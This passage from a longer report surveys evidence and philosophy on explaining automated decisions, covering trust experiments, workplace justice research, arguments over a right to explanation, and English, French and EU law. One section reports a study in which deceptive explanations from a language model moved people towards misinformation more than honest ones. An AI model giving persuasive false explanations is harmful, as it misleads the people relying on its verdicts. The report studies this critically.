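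A more recent trial also found no special effect of the word "because". Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, asked students aged about 18 to wear a movement sensor for a week. Of 375 students, 280 chose to get daily text reminders, some of which began with a reason such as "Because your participation is precious". The students who got reasons wore the sensor for no longer than the others. The reasons may have been too weak to persuade teenagers, but according to the popular version of the 1978 study, even weak reasons should work.

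### Explanations from employers

Employees usually can't refuse a pay cut, whereas strangers at a photocopier can say no, so research on how employees react to explanations is closer to the case of the loan applicant. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of this research. In one early experiment, business students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and the half who also read an excuse for it rated the manager as fairer. In a follow-up, students recalled a time when their own boss had turned down a request. The better they thought the boss's explanation had been, the less anger and resentment they reported.

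The first design can show that the excuse caused the higher ratings, because the researchers decided who read it. But the manager was imaginary and the students lost nothing. The second design concerns real refusals, but a student who already liked her boss might remember the boss's explanation as a good one. Many field studies share this weakness, since they ask employees whether managers explained a decision adequately and then compare the answers with how the employees feel about the decision.

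Jerald Greenberg's 1990 study of employee theft is unusual because it measured behaviour. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the cut thoroughly and with evident regret, while managers at the other said little. Theft rose at both plants, but it rose less at the plant given the thorough explanation. Each kind of explanation was used at only one plant, so other differences between the plants could have contributed to the result. Greenberg also could not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the regret.

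*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 54 independent samples from this literature. It found that explanations strongly affected judgements of fairness. They also strongly affected cooperation, retaliation (including theft and complaints) and withdrawal (including quitting and absence), so the results bear on acceptance as well as opinion. Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes than after favourable ones.

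This fits an earlier review of 45 samples, *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), which found that the fairness of a procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad. For example, a woman who gets her loan has little reason to ask how the company decided.

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that excuses worked better than justifications. In this literature, a manager who offers an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it, for instance by saying that the firm lost its biggest customer. A manager who offers a justification takes responsibility but argues that the outcome is not as bad as it looks, perhaps because a pay cut will save jobs.

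If people accepted decisions because the reasons for them were good, excuses would be unlikely to do better, since an excuse tells people whom not to blame and need not defend the decision. "The computer turned you down" has the form of an excuse, and a company might hope it would calm applicants in the same way. The meta-analysis did not test that, and applicants might just as well blame the company for using the computer.

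Job applicants are another group that organisations often reject. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples totalling 3,481 people. Explanations improved applicants' sense of fairness and their view of the organisation, and the effect on fairness was larger in real hiring than in laboratories. Explanations also raised applicants' scores on ability tests by motivating them. Explanations can only raise scores if applicants receive them before the test, so at least some of them described the selection procedure rather than giving reasons for a rejection.

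All this evidence is at least seventeen years old and concerns decisions that people made. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that researchers credit explanations with two benefits, the information they contain and the respect they convey. A letter that a lender's software produces in a second may contain the same information as a manager's explanation, but it less obviously conveys respect.

### Stated trust in AI systems

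For AI, the largest summary is Atf and Lewis's *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025). They found 1,305 papers on explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024 and kept 90. The average correlation between the two was about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this shows that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the thresholds they cite.

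The studies' results also vary, and roughly 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to just under 0.4. A bank therefore could not tell from the average whether explaining its own model would affect its customers' trust.

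A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Explanations may increase trust, but people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it understandable, and good product design could raise both ratings. In addition, 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews and observation, so it is unclear what a correlation means in those studies.

One study that Atf and Lewis describe suggests that trust can depend more on who made a tool than on how well it is explained. Residents of a district in Vienna helped design a tool that calculated their personal carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it had little effect on their experience of the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

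Experiments are better at identifying causes. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed them seven charts of the kind engineers use to explain a model, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once on its own and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model in the chart worked and that they trusted its prediction.

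Average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 with the written explanation, and perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Trust rose mainly among people whose perceived understanding had also risen. In the statistical analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the total 0.26 increase in trust, and the remainder was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar results.

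This is good evidence that the text raised stated trust, at least while people were looking at it, but weaker evidence about why. Truss and colleagues measured understanding but did not vary it independently, so participants who simply liked the longer page might have rated both their understanding and their trust higher. They also did not test whether people who felt they understood the model really did. And they had told the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where it could. The text about circuit boards, for instance, said that highlighting suspicious areas had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Anyone might trust a system more after reading about its record, even though the record does not explain the system's decision.

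Explanations can also help people use a system much more effectively without making them trust it much more. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust the settings of an imaginary egg-cooking machine until the egg came out soft-boiled. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best settings, recommended values that were deliberately a little off. Participants produced a perfect egg in 29% of tasks without an explanation, and in 54% with an explanation of which settings to change and within what range. Their average score on a trust questionnaire rose only from 58.6 to 61.2.

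Everyone did the tasks without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The explanations also contained extra advice. A cook told to leave the altitude alone and lower the yolk temperature has a better instruction than before, whether or not she knows why the optimiser gave it. Trust went up after people had started to succeed, so the success itself may have raised it.

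In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) ran a simulated loan-approval game and reported average trust of 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The difference is large, but the study had only 15 participants in four groups, so each average comes from about four people, which is too few to support any conclusion. The participants were also reviewing other people's applications, so unlike a refused applicant, they had nothing to lose.

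### Official decisions and empty explanations

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, studied this question using two scenarios involving public authorities. In one, an algorithm led to a visa refusal, and in the other, to a suspicion of welfare fraud. He distinguished explainability from accessibility, or whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm. Explaining the result increased perceived trustworthiness more than giving access did. The explanation also made the official who handled the case seem somewhat more trustworthy.

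The effects differed between the two scenarios, so they may not extend to the many other decisions that governments automate. Participants also gave opinions about trustworthiness in an imagined decision, which may not predict whether they would accept a real one. A real applicant who found the visa office trustworthy might still appeal, since appealing is a small burden compared with losing the visa.

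In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of the photocopier study to an algorithm. They built an app that recommended meals and gave its 30 participants no explanation, a real one or a "placebic" one that contained no information. Participants trusted the app about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Choosing a meal is also a minor matter, like the small favours in the 1978 study, and nobody seems to have shown that an empty explanation helps people accept a serious loss.

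The form of an explanation may impress people even when they get little from its content. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in explanations made up of numbers.

### Reliance on right and wrong advice

When an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision, more acceptance is not always an improvement. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer follows its advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She follows 56 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 6 of the 20 mistaken ones, so she makes 62 right decisions. If explanations lead her to follow 85% of the recommendations, again whether they are right or wrong, she makes 71 right decisions. But she also follows 17 mistaken recommendations instead of 14, and she is no better at telling which ones are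 mistaken. She would make 80 right decisions if she accepted every recommendation without considering the applications.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations whether or not these were correct. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Their decisions with the system's help were no better when it gave explanations than when it showed only its answer and its confidence.

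Meta-analyses have found similar results. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with an explained AI system than with no help at all, but could not detect any benefit over the same kind of system without explanations. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all tested systems much weaker than those of 2026.

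Explanations did help with the circuit boards. When a system highlights part of a board, an inspector can quickly check the recommendation by looking there for a missing component. By contrast, a loan officer who learns that the model gave great weight to an applicant's credit history still can't check whether the applicant will repay. This difference would explain much of the disagreement among the studies, although few of them set out to test it.

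Language models can give fluent explanations for wrong answers. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*. Participants rated how far they believed news headlines, then saw an AI system's verdict on each and rated them again. Sometimes the system called a true headline false or a false one true. People moved further towards the wrong answer when the system explained its false verdict than when it gave the verdict alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Logically invalid explanations persuaded people less, so participants did pay some attention to the content, but that would not have helped them detect a valid argument from a false premise.

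An explanation can also mislead people even when the advice is correct. Truss and colleagues describe experiments in which a system gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. Participants learned the faulty reasoning and kept using it after the system was no longer available.

Some trust that is reported as misplaced may be justified. According to Atf and Lewis, Ayoub and colleagues found that explanations of a model that checked claims about COVID-19 raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis take this as a warning about relying on incorrect information, but the participants were rating their trust in the model's predictions. If the model correctly labelled the false claims as false, people were right to trust it more.

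### Explanations that reveal something objectionable

Folkes's queue-jumpers who said they didn't want to wait would have done better with a different reason. Their explanation was clear, but it showed that they had no better claim to the machine than the people they asked. A lender that tells an applicant it refused her because of her neighbourhood may get the same reaction, however well it writes the letter.

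Truss and colleagues cite studies in which explanations lowered trust in AI systems because they showed that a model depended on an accidental pattern in its data or was very unsure of its prediction. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who say that understandable models "could also engender distrust" because they let users work out whether to trust them. For these researchers, a fall in trust can be a success, but a study that treats every rise in trust as a good result would count an explanation that exposed a faulty model as a failure.

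An explanation can reduce trust even when it reveals nothing improper. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course whose essays other students had marked. An algorithm then adjusted the marks to correct for harsh and lenient markers. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read a short explanation of how the adjustment worked. When they also saw the original marks and the size of the adjustment, their trust fell again. Kizilcec did not establish why, but the original marks may have given disappointed students something to dispute. Students who got roughly the grade they expected trusted the process about equally whatever they read.

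### When acceptance rises and what that proves

In both workplace studies and Kizilcec's course, reasons mattered most to people who had just had bad news. People are also more likely to accept a decision if they find the reasons credible and sincere, and if the reasons don't reveal a motive or method they object to. When little is at stake, an empty reason may be enough, though the experiments supporting this are small. For AI, researchers have good evidence that explanations modestly raise stated trust, but much less evidence on whether people with something to lose stop contesting the result.

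People may accept a decision even when the reasons given for it are bad. They accept reasons that contain no information, excuses that only shift the blame, and false arguments from a language model. A company can end up using reasons like these without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the lender drafts ten versions of its refusal letter, sends each to a thousand applicants and keeps the one that leads to the fewest appeals. This procedure doesn't test whether a letter is true. If applicants appeal less often when the letter cites "your credit history" than when it cites "your postcode", the lender will end up blaming credit histories, even if the model mostly used postcodes.

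A better test would look at who accepts the decision. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 refusals and finds that 100 were mistakes. With no explanation, 20% of applicants appeal, whether they were refused correctly or wrongly, so there are 200 appeals and 80 of the wrongly refused never challenge the decision. A soothing letter reduces the rate to 5% in both groups, which means 50 appeals and 95 wrongly refused people who don't appeal. A more informative letter lets applicants see which facts the model got wrong. Only 10% of the correctly refused applicants then appeal, but 60% of the wrongly refused do, for a total of 150 appeals. Judged by acceptance alone, the soothing letter is better, but with it 55 more wrongly refused people fail to appeal than with the informative letter.

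## Whether people are owed reasons for decisions about them

With the soothing letter, 95 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants never appealed. Even if the company revised the letter until everyone accepted its decisions and nobody appealed, it might still be wronging people by not telling them why it refused them. Several philosophers think it would be, but they disagree about whom the duty to give reasons protects, and therefore about what the company has to say and to whom.

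### Planning and contesting

Kate Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. and he dies a year later without ever learning the charge. He had no way to obey rules he didn't know or to answer the accusation against him. Vredenburgh compares his situation to that of teachers in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to help identify bad teachers and fire them. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to tell them why.

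Vredenburgh thinks such people lack "informed self-advocacy". By this she means being able to tell rule-makers what one wants and values, to plan one's conduct so as to meet the rules, and to hold deciders to account for mistakes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
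3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The right to reasons also applies to private companies if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. A mortgage lender probably owes applicants reasons, but someone who turns down a stranger's business offer does not.

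A critic might deny the third step and say that evidence of unfairness is enough to dispute a decision. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use of it is doubtful. She needs to hear why the employer thinks the score is relevant before she can dispute it.

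People need to know the rule and the main normative reasons for it to contest decisions and influence the rules. To plan, they need to know what generally helps people satisfy the rule, such as the habits that make borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh does not think they usually need the decider's motivating reasons. Her example is the Australian government's Robodebt system, which looked for welfare overpayments by averaging each person's yearly income across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The system would calculate that she earned $1,000 every fortnight and demand money back. Anyone who knows the averaging rule can see the mistake without studying her file.

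The example suits her argument because the mistake was in the rule itself and affected everyone with irregular earnings. Knowing the rule would help someone much less if their file contained another person's income.

The fourth step is also open to dispute. An explanation has to be simple enough to use, and it has to be true, or people will plan badly and appeal on the wrong grounds. Tailoring such explanations to every applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules at a high level and that experts help people apply them for free. A lender could keep its complex model for making decisions and explain them with simpler, approximately correct rules. That keeps costs down, but rules that are right for most applicants can still be wrong for the person asking for an explanation.

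### What the powerful owe the public

While Vredenburgh's right belongs to the decision subject, Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community. He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's options, prospects and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI concentrates it. The head of the company behind COMPAS, a program that informs American decisions about whom to detain before trial, could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Lazar's argument is:

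1. In general, people may exercise power over others only if they do so legitimately and with proper authority.
2. They meet those standards only if the people who authorise them can find out that they do.
3. When they use an AI system to decide, people can find this out only if someone can explain how the decisions come about.
4. So those who exercise power through AI must be able to explain their decisions to the public.

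Lazar considers power legitimate if those who hold it stay within set limits, follow public rules, treat like cases alike and respond to challenges. Proper authority is the right to exercise power at all, which he thinks people get when those subject to their power authorise them, typically through democratic processes.

The second premise is the most controversial, since a government could follow every rule in secret. To defend it, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. Even if she is genuine, she can't prove it, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority. One could equally say that she has authority but no means of showing it. The duty holds either way, because citizens should not have to take an official's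 word that she is acting within her powers.

Lazar also gives a reason based on equality. The public is the equal of its officials only if it can restrain them, which requires being able to see what they do.

The public would need to know which rules the system applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed a result, and who authorised the people in charge. The institution only has to be able to produce this information on demand, not send it to every applicant. An army that uses AI against an enemy may limit disclosure to elected representatives, in private.

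Under Lazar's argument, the company may owe the woman who wanted $71,000 no explanation if a regulator can get a full account of the model. To claim one, she needs Vredenburgh's argument, which Lazar regards as complementary to his own. His argument is also weaker for private lenders than for courts and welfare offices. A company that merely has the public's permission to do business must be able to show that it has that permission, but Lazar accepts that the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. Those standards do apply to platforms that enforce copyright law on a government's behalf.

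### Legitimacy as a belief

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean the widespread belief among people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. He argues that this belief depends partly on people having reasons they can understand. An opaque system gives them none, so even its accurate decisions look arbitrary. A lack of reasons therefore undermines legitimacy, and regulators should treat it as seriously as inaccuracy or danger.

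Social media is his main example of useful technology that lacks legitimacy. Platforms made it much easier to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules for everyone's speech.

Abiri's conclusion depends on how people react to reasons, so the mixed evidence on acceptance bears on it. If legitimacy is only a belief, a letter giving false reasons would seem to remedy a lack of legitimacy as long as it satisfied everyone. Abiri could reply that he also describes opacity as preventing people from forming *justified* beliefs, which a false letter would not give them. But then he needs the further premise that people are entitled to judge those who rule them on the basis of true information, which makes his argument much like Lazar's. Without that premise, his argument gives institutions a strong practical reason to explain themselves but does not show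 that they owe anyone an explanation.

When institutions can't explain each output, Abiri would accept published principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it will not do, short letters in plain language for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

### Objections to a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public decisions need reasons citizens can share, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. For example, a welfare office might correct more mistakes by paying staff to recheck refusals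 than by spending the same money on explanatory letters.

They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of social and scientific policy. Governments set vaccination schedules using statistical models that few citizens could follow, and hardly anyone claims a right to have those models explained to them personally. The objection has force against people who ask for explanations only from machines, but less against Vredenburgh, whose right applies to any hierarchical institution that people can't avoid, including the wholly human court that condemned Josef K.

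Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But rarity alone doesn't rule out a right. We let all defendants see the evidence against them, even though most find no forgery in it, because nobody can tell beforehand who will. How much the concession matters depends on how burdensome explanations are to provide and whether less burdensome checks would catch the same errors.

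Giving people reasons could make decisions less accurate. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 loan applicants, and a scorecard that anyone can read wrongly refuses 350. A lender that switches to the scorecard so that it can explain its decisions denies 50 more people loans they could have repaid. But if the explanations help 80 of the 350 show what went wrong and get their refusals reversed, only 270 wrong refusals remain. If hardly anyone appeals, the scorecard still leaves more people wrongly refused than the opaque model does.

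The philosopher Alex John London raises this objection about medicine, where most of us would choose a poorly understood treatment over a well-understood one if it worked better. Lazar replies that in medicine, unlike in many other uses of AI, researchers can verify a treatment in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A lender's interests differ from an applicant's, and nobody learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. He adds that even if a wise and benign dictator governed accurately, his subjects would still have good reason to overthrow him. That reply works better against governments than against banks, because people don't generally expect to elect those who run a bank.

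An institution can also explain a decision perfectly and still act unjustly. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because we don't lend to people from your part of town." The explanation is clear and may well be true, but the applicant is treated no better for it, and the lender still owes them more than an explanation. Defenders of a right to explanation can accept this, since they claim only that explanations help people fight injustice.

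Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that the main duties deciders owe the people they decide about are "duties of consideration" rather than duties to explain. These duties concern both what deciders find out and what they do, and the paper argues that automated decision-making sometimes violates them. A manager who throws away half the applications for a job unread fails those applicants even if she hires someone excellent, and honestly telling them what she did would not put it right. A loan officer who passes on an opaque model's verdict may be in a similar position, because she doesn't know which facts about the applicant it is based on.

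On this view, the remedy may be to decide differently, since a better letter would not be enough. Grant and colleagues count violations of these duties as a weighty consideration against opaque systems, though other considerations could outweigh it. Their position could hold even if, as Karlan and Kugelberg argue, there is no right to an explanation, because an applicant could be owed proper consideration without being owed an account of it.

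### Justification as a substitute

If explanations are hard to get from opaque models and don't make decisions just, perhaps people should ask for justifications instead, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that a right to a justification is what matters to decision subjects, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

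The proposal rests on the distinction between motivating reasons, such as the judge's grudge in the fraud case, and normative reasons, such as the documents that proved the fraud. In one of the proposal's examples, a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" in an American statute includes wetlands. Whether her opinion persuades depends on the evidence she cites about the law and the waters, not on whether she loves wetlands.

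Babic and colleagues think an effective explanation would have to supply motivating reasons, which people cannot get from an opaque model. They argue that the usual technical methods are meant to provide these reasons but produce rationalisations. Normative reasons don't depend on what happened inside the model, so people can give them afterwards without pretending to know how it worked.

Two medical cases are meant to show that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using AI ethically. In one, a model predicts when patients will die, loosely based on a Stanford system that used health records to predict death within 3 to 12 months. The ethical question is whether doctors should tell patients the prediction, which could upend the rest of their lives. Explaining how the model reached its prediction doesn't answer that question. In the other case, a model decides who gets scarce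 donated organs, and people need to ask whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable.

The examples show that an explanation leaves the main ethical question open, but it may still be useful. For example, a patient who has been told she will probably die within a year may want to know whether the prediction relied on a diagnosis her doctors have since withdrawn.

Another example is a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating organs that weighs all the proper factors properly but also reduces a patient's chance by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can understand the rule, and anyone who does will trust it less. Babic and colleagues correctly conclude that understanding is not sufficient for trust.

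To show what a justification would involve, they imagine Tom, who is waiting for a kidney and wants to know why he is so low in the queue. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of good-quality life with those of other patients. It might also rule out considerations such as race or religion, whatever the consequences. Suppose the queue contains 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The white patients hold the first 50 places, and Tom, who is black, is 57th. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that order.

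Babic and colleagues consider one possible justification, that a fair lottery happened to produce this order. They leave open whether a justification should concern the procedure, the outcome or both, and suspect that the answer varies from case to case. A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10<sup>29</sup> draws. So if the hospital offers this justification, Tom will want to know whether there really was a lottery, which is a question about how the decision was made.

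They would not require justifications everywhere. Nobody needs one for each trade a stock-market algorithm makes, but a patient may have a right to one when a hospital refuses them a scarce treatment. In cases between these extremes, a person might have to apply for one. They want humans to write the justifications, because they doubt that a machine can choose between moral principles. Requiring a written justification exposes the decider's reasons to criticism, makes society stop and think, and shows respect for the person who loses out. They acknowledge that an institution could use justifications merely to placate people, but they reject that as a reason for giving them.

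The philosopher Scott Robbins made a related proposal in 2019. As Babic and colleagues present it, he holds that the demand for an explanation should apply to the decision, not to the doctor or algorithm that makes it. A patient should learn why surgery is the right choice for her, whoever or whatever recommended it. But Robbins also points out that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they don't need machine learning to make the decision.

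Babic and colleagues disagree with him about the catch. A law school might know that only college grades and admission test scores should count, and still need a model to find the best way to combine them. That is a good reply, and with two inputs the school can be sure nothing else counted. But a lender whose model uses 400 inputs, some closely related to neighbourhood or sex, can't be sure of that just by listing acceptable considerations.

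The disagreement with Vredenburgh is smaller than the titles of the two papers suggest. She also denies that people usually need motivating reasons, and half of what she calls explanation is the normative reasons for a rule and for applying it. Lazar disagrees more with the proposal. He objects that a justification shows only whether a decision was good, not whether the decider followed proper procedures or had the authority to decide. He also points out that people may need an explanation most when a decision has no justification.

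### An error inside a justified policy

Suppose the finance company refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. The model predicts well, independent reviewers find the policy fair, and the company publishes a justification that convinces nearly everyone. But a credit agency has mistakenly put a stranger's unpaid debt on the file of the woman who wanted $71,000. The model therefore predicts a 14% risk of default for her, instead of the 6% it would have predicted from a correct file.

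Refusing her the loan was unjustified, because the reasons for the policy are reasons to lend to her. Babic and colleagues can accept this, since they want individual decisions justified as well as policies. But the mistake is hard to detect, because the published justification looks just as good with it as without it. One mistake among 4,000 refusals changes the error rate by only 0.025 percentage points.

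The company could find this error without knowing how the model reached 14%. It could show her the file and let her correct it, or ask a second officer to decide again from her own bank statements. If the officer approves the loan, the company knows that something went wrong. For such mistakes, an explanation may be superfluous, as Karlan and Kugelberg would expect. But a longer file is harder to check. She would spot a false entry among five, but among 400 she would need an explanation of her individual decision that showed which entries had raised her score.

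A lender's file on someone can be accurate and still leave out an important fact. In a survey in Rwanda, described in the Center for Financial Inclusion's *Understanding the Decision*, a 52-year-old woman said that a lender refused her because she had repaid late while she was very ill in hospital. She said she would have told the lender about her condition if it had called to explain. Checking the file for errors would not have helped, since she had repaid late. She needed to know that the late payment had counted against her, and the explanation had to give the actual reason for the refusal. If the lender had cited the late payment because it sounded reasonable, when something else had lowered her score, she could have sent in her hospital records without changing the decision.

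Forbidden factors are harder to detect. Suppose the file is now correct, but the model rates the applicant's risk at 14% and would rate a man with the same file at 9%. A second officer might approve her loan, but the company could attribute that to a difference in judgement. To find the cause, somebody has to change her sex in the file and run the model again, which produces a counterfactual explanation of her refusal.

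If the model would give the man 12%, even that comparison may fail. Both are over the limit, so the refusal stands whichever sex is in the file, and a second officer would refuse her too. Every check on the outcome would support the decision, and only somebody who looked at what moved the score would find that being a woman had counted against her. A strict defender of justification might say that the company has not wronged her, because good normative reasons support the refusal. Yet Babic and colleagues accept, in a footnote, that evidence of a judge taking a bribe would be relevant on appeal. They call this an extreme exception and do not say that the verdict must also have been wrong. If a bribe matters even when the verdict is right, it is hard to see why a penalty for being a woman would not matter when the refusal is right.

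The rule about red sports cars creates the same problem for them. People distrust that rule because they can read it. Suppose the penalty were hidden in an opaque model and reduced a driver's chance of getting an organ from 30% to 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, an auditor would need roughly 1,800 patients who drive red sports cars. If 2% of patients drive one, the auditor would need records on about 90,000 patients, and someone would first have to think of recording what car each patient drives.

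Babic and colleagues discuss a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. They say the policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if doctors are missing illness in the black patients. The hospital needs an explanation of why it refused the black patients to tell which is true.

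Checking a refusal requires a faithful account of which facts about the applicant affected it and in which direction, not a complete account of the model. In many cases an independent reviewer could do the checking. But when a fact is missing, like the Rwandan borrower's illness, the applicant herself has to be told, because only she knows what to add. Karlan and Kugelberg may still be right that decisions that only an explanation could expose are rare, but an institution that gives no explanations cannot count them.

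## What the law requires an automated decision to state

Statutes in the United States and the European Union already entitle the woman who wanted $71,000 to some account of the lender's refusal, although they differ on how much the lender must tell her. Courts worked out what counts as stating a reason much earlier, in cases about public bodies.

### The duty of public bodies

English courts have never recognised a general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but they require reasons where fairness demands them. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had set the minimum terms of several prisoners serving life sentences without telling them why. The House of Lords held that he had to give reasons, partly because the prisoners could not otherwise know whether they had grounds to challenge his decisions. Other legal systems put the duty in writing. The American Administrative Procedure Act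 of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to give brief reasons when they deny a request, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions.

Adequate reasons can be short. *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) concerned a planning inspector who let a Gypsy woman in poor health keep her mobile home on protected land. The council argued that his reasons were inadequate, but the House of Lords disagreed. It held that reasons must let the reader understand why the official decided as he did and how he resolved the main disputed issues, but that they need not answer every argument.

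The official also has to give the reasons he acted on. In *Ermakov* (1995), a London council refused to house a family, and the officer later gave the court different reasons from those in his refusal letter. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on the new reasons and quashed the refusal. English authorities may clarify their reasons in court but can rarely replace them.

When a public decision in France involves an algorithm, the person concerned has a legal right to ask how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters and weights it applied to her, and what operations it carried out. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control. The body must understand the algorithm well enough to explain in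 detail how it treated the person.

American courts have been more lenient when a human decides with a program's help. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* discusses the 2016 case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge in Wisconsin had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The program's maker kept its formula secret, but the state's Supreme Court accepted this because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence.

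### The GDPR and the disputed right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a company needs such a decision to enter into a contract and cases where the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must at least let the person express her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

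Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but Article 22 does not. The recital is part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. For years scholars disagreed about whether these provisions created a right to an explanation or something narrower. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, courts in Amsterdam and Austria required companies to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases, from which an applicant could not learn what had counted against her.

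The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency could not avoid the GDPR by arguing that the operator had made the final decision. The Court had already held, in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

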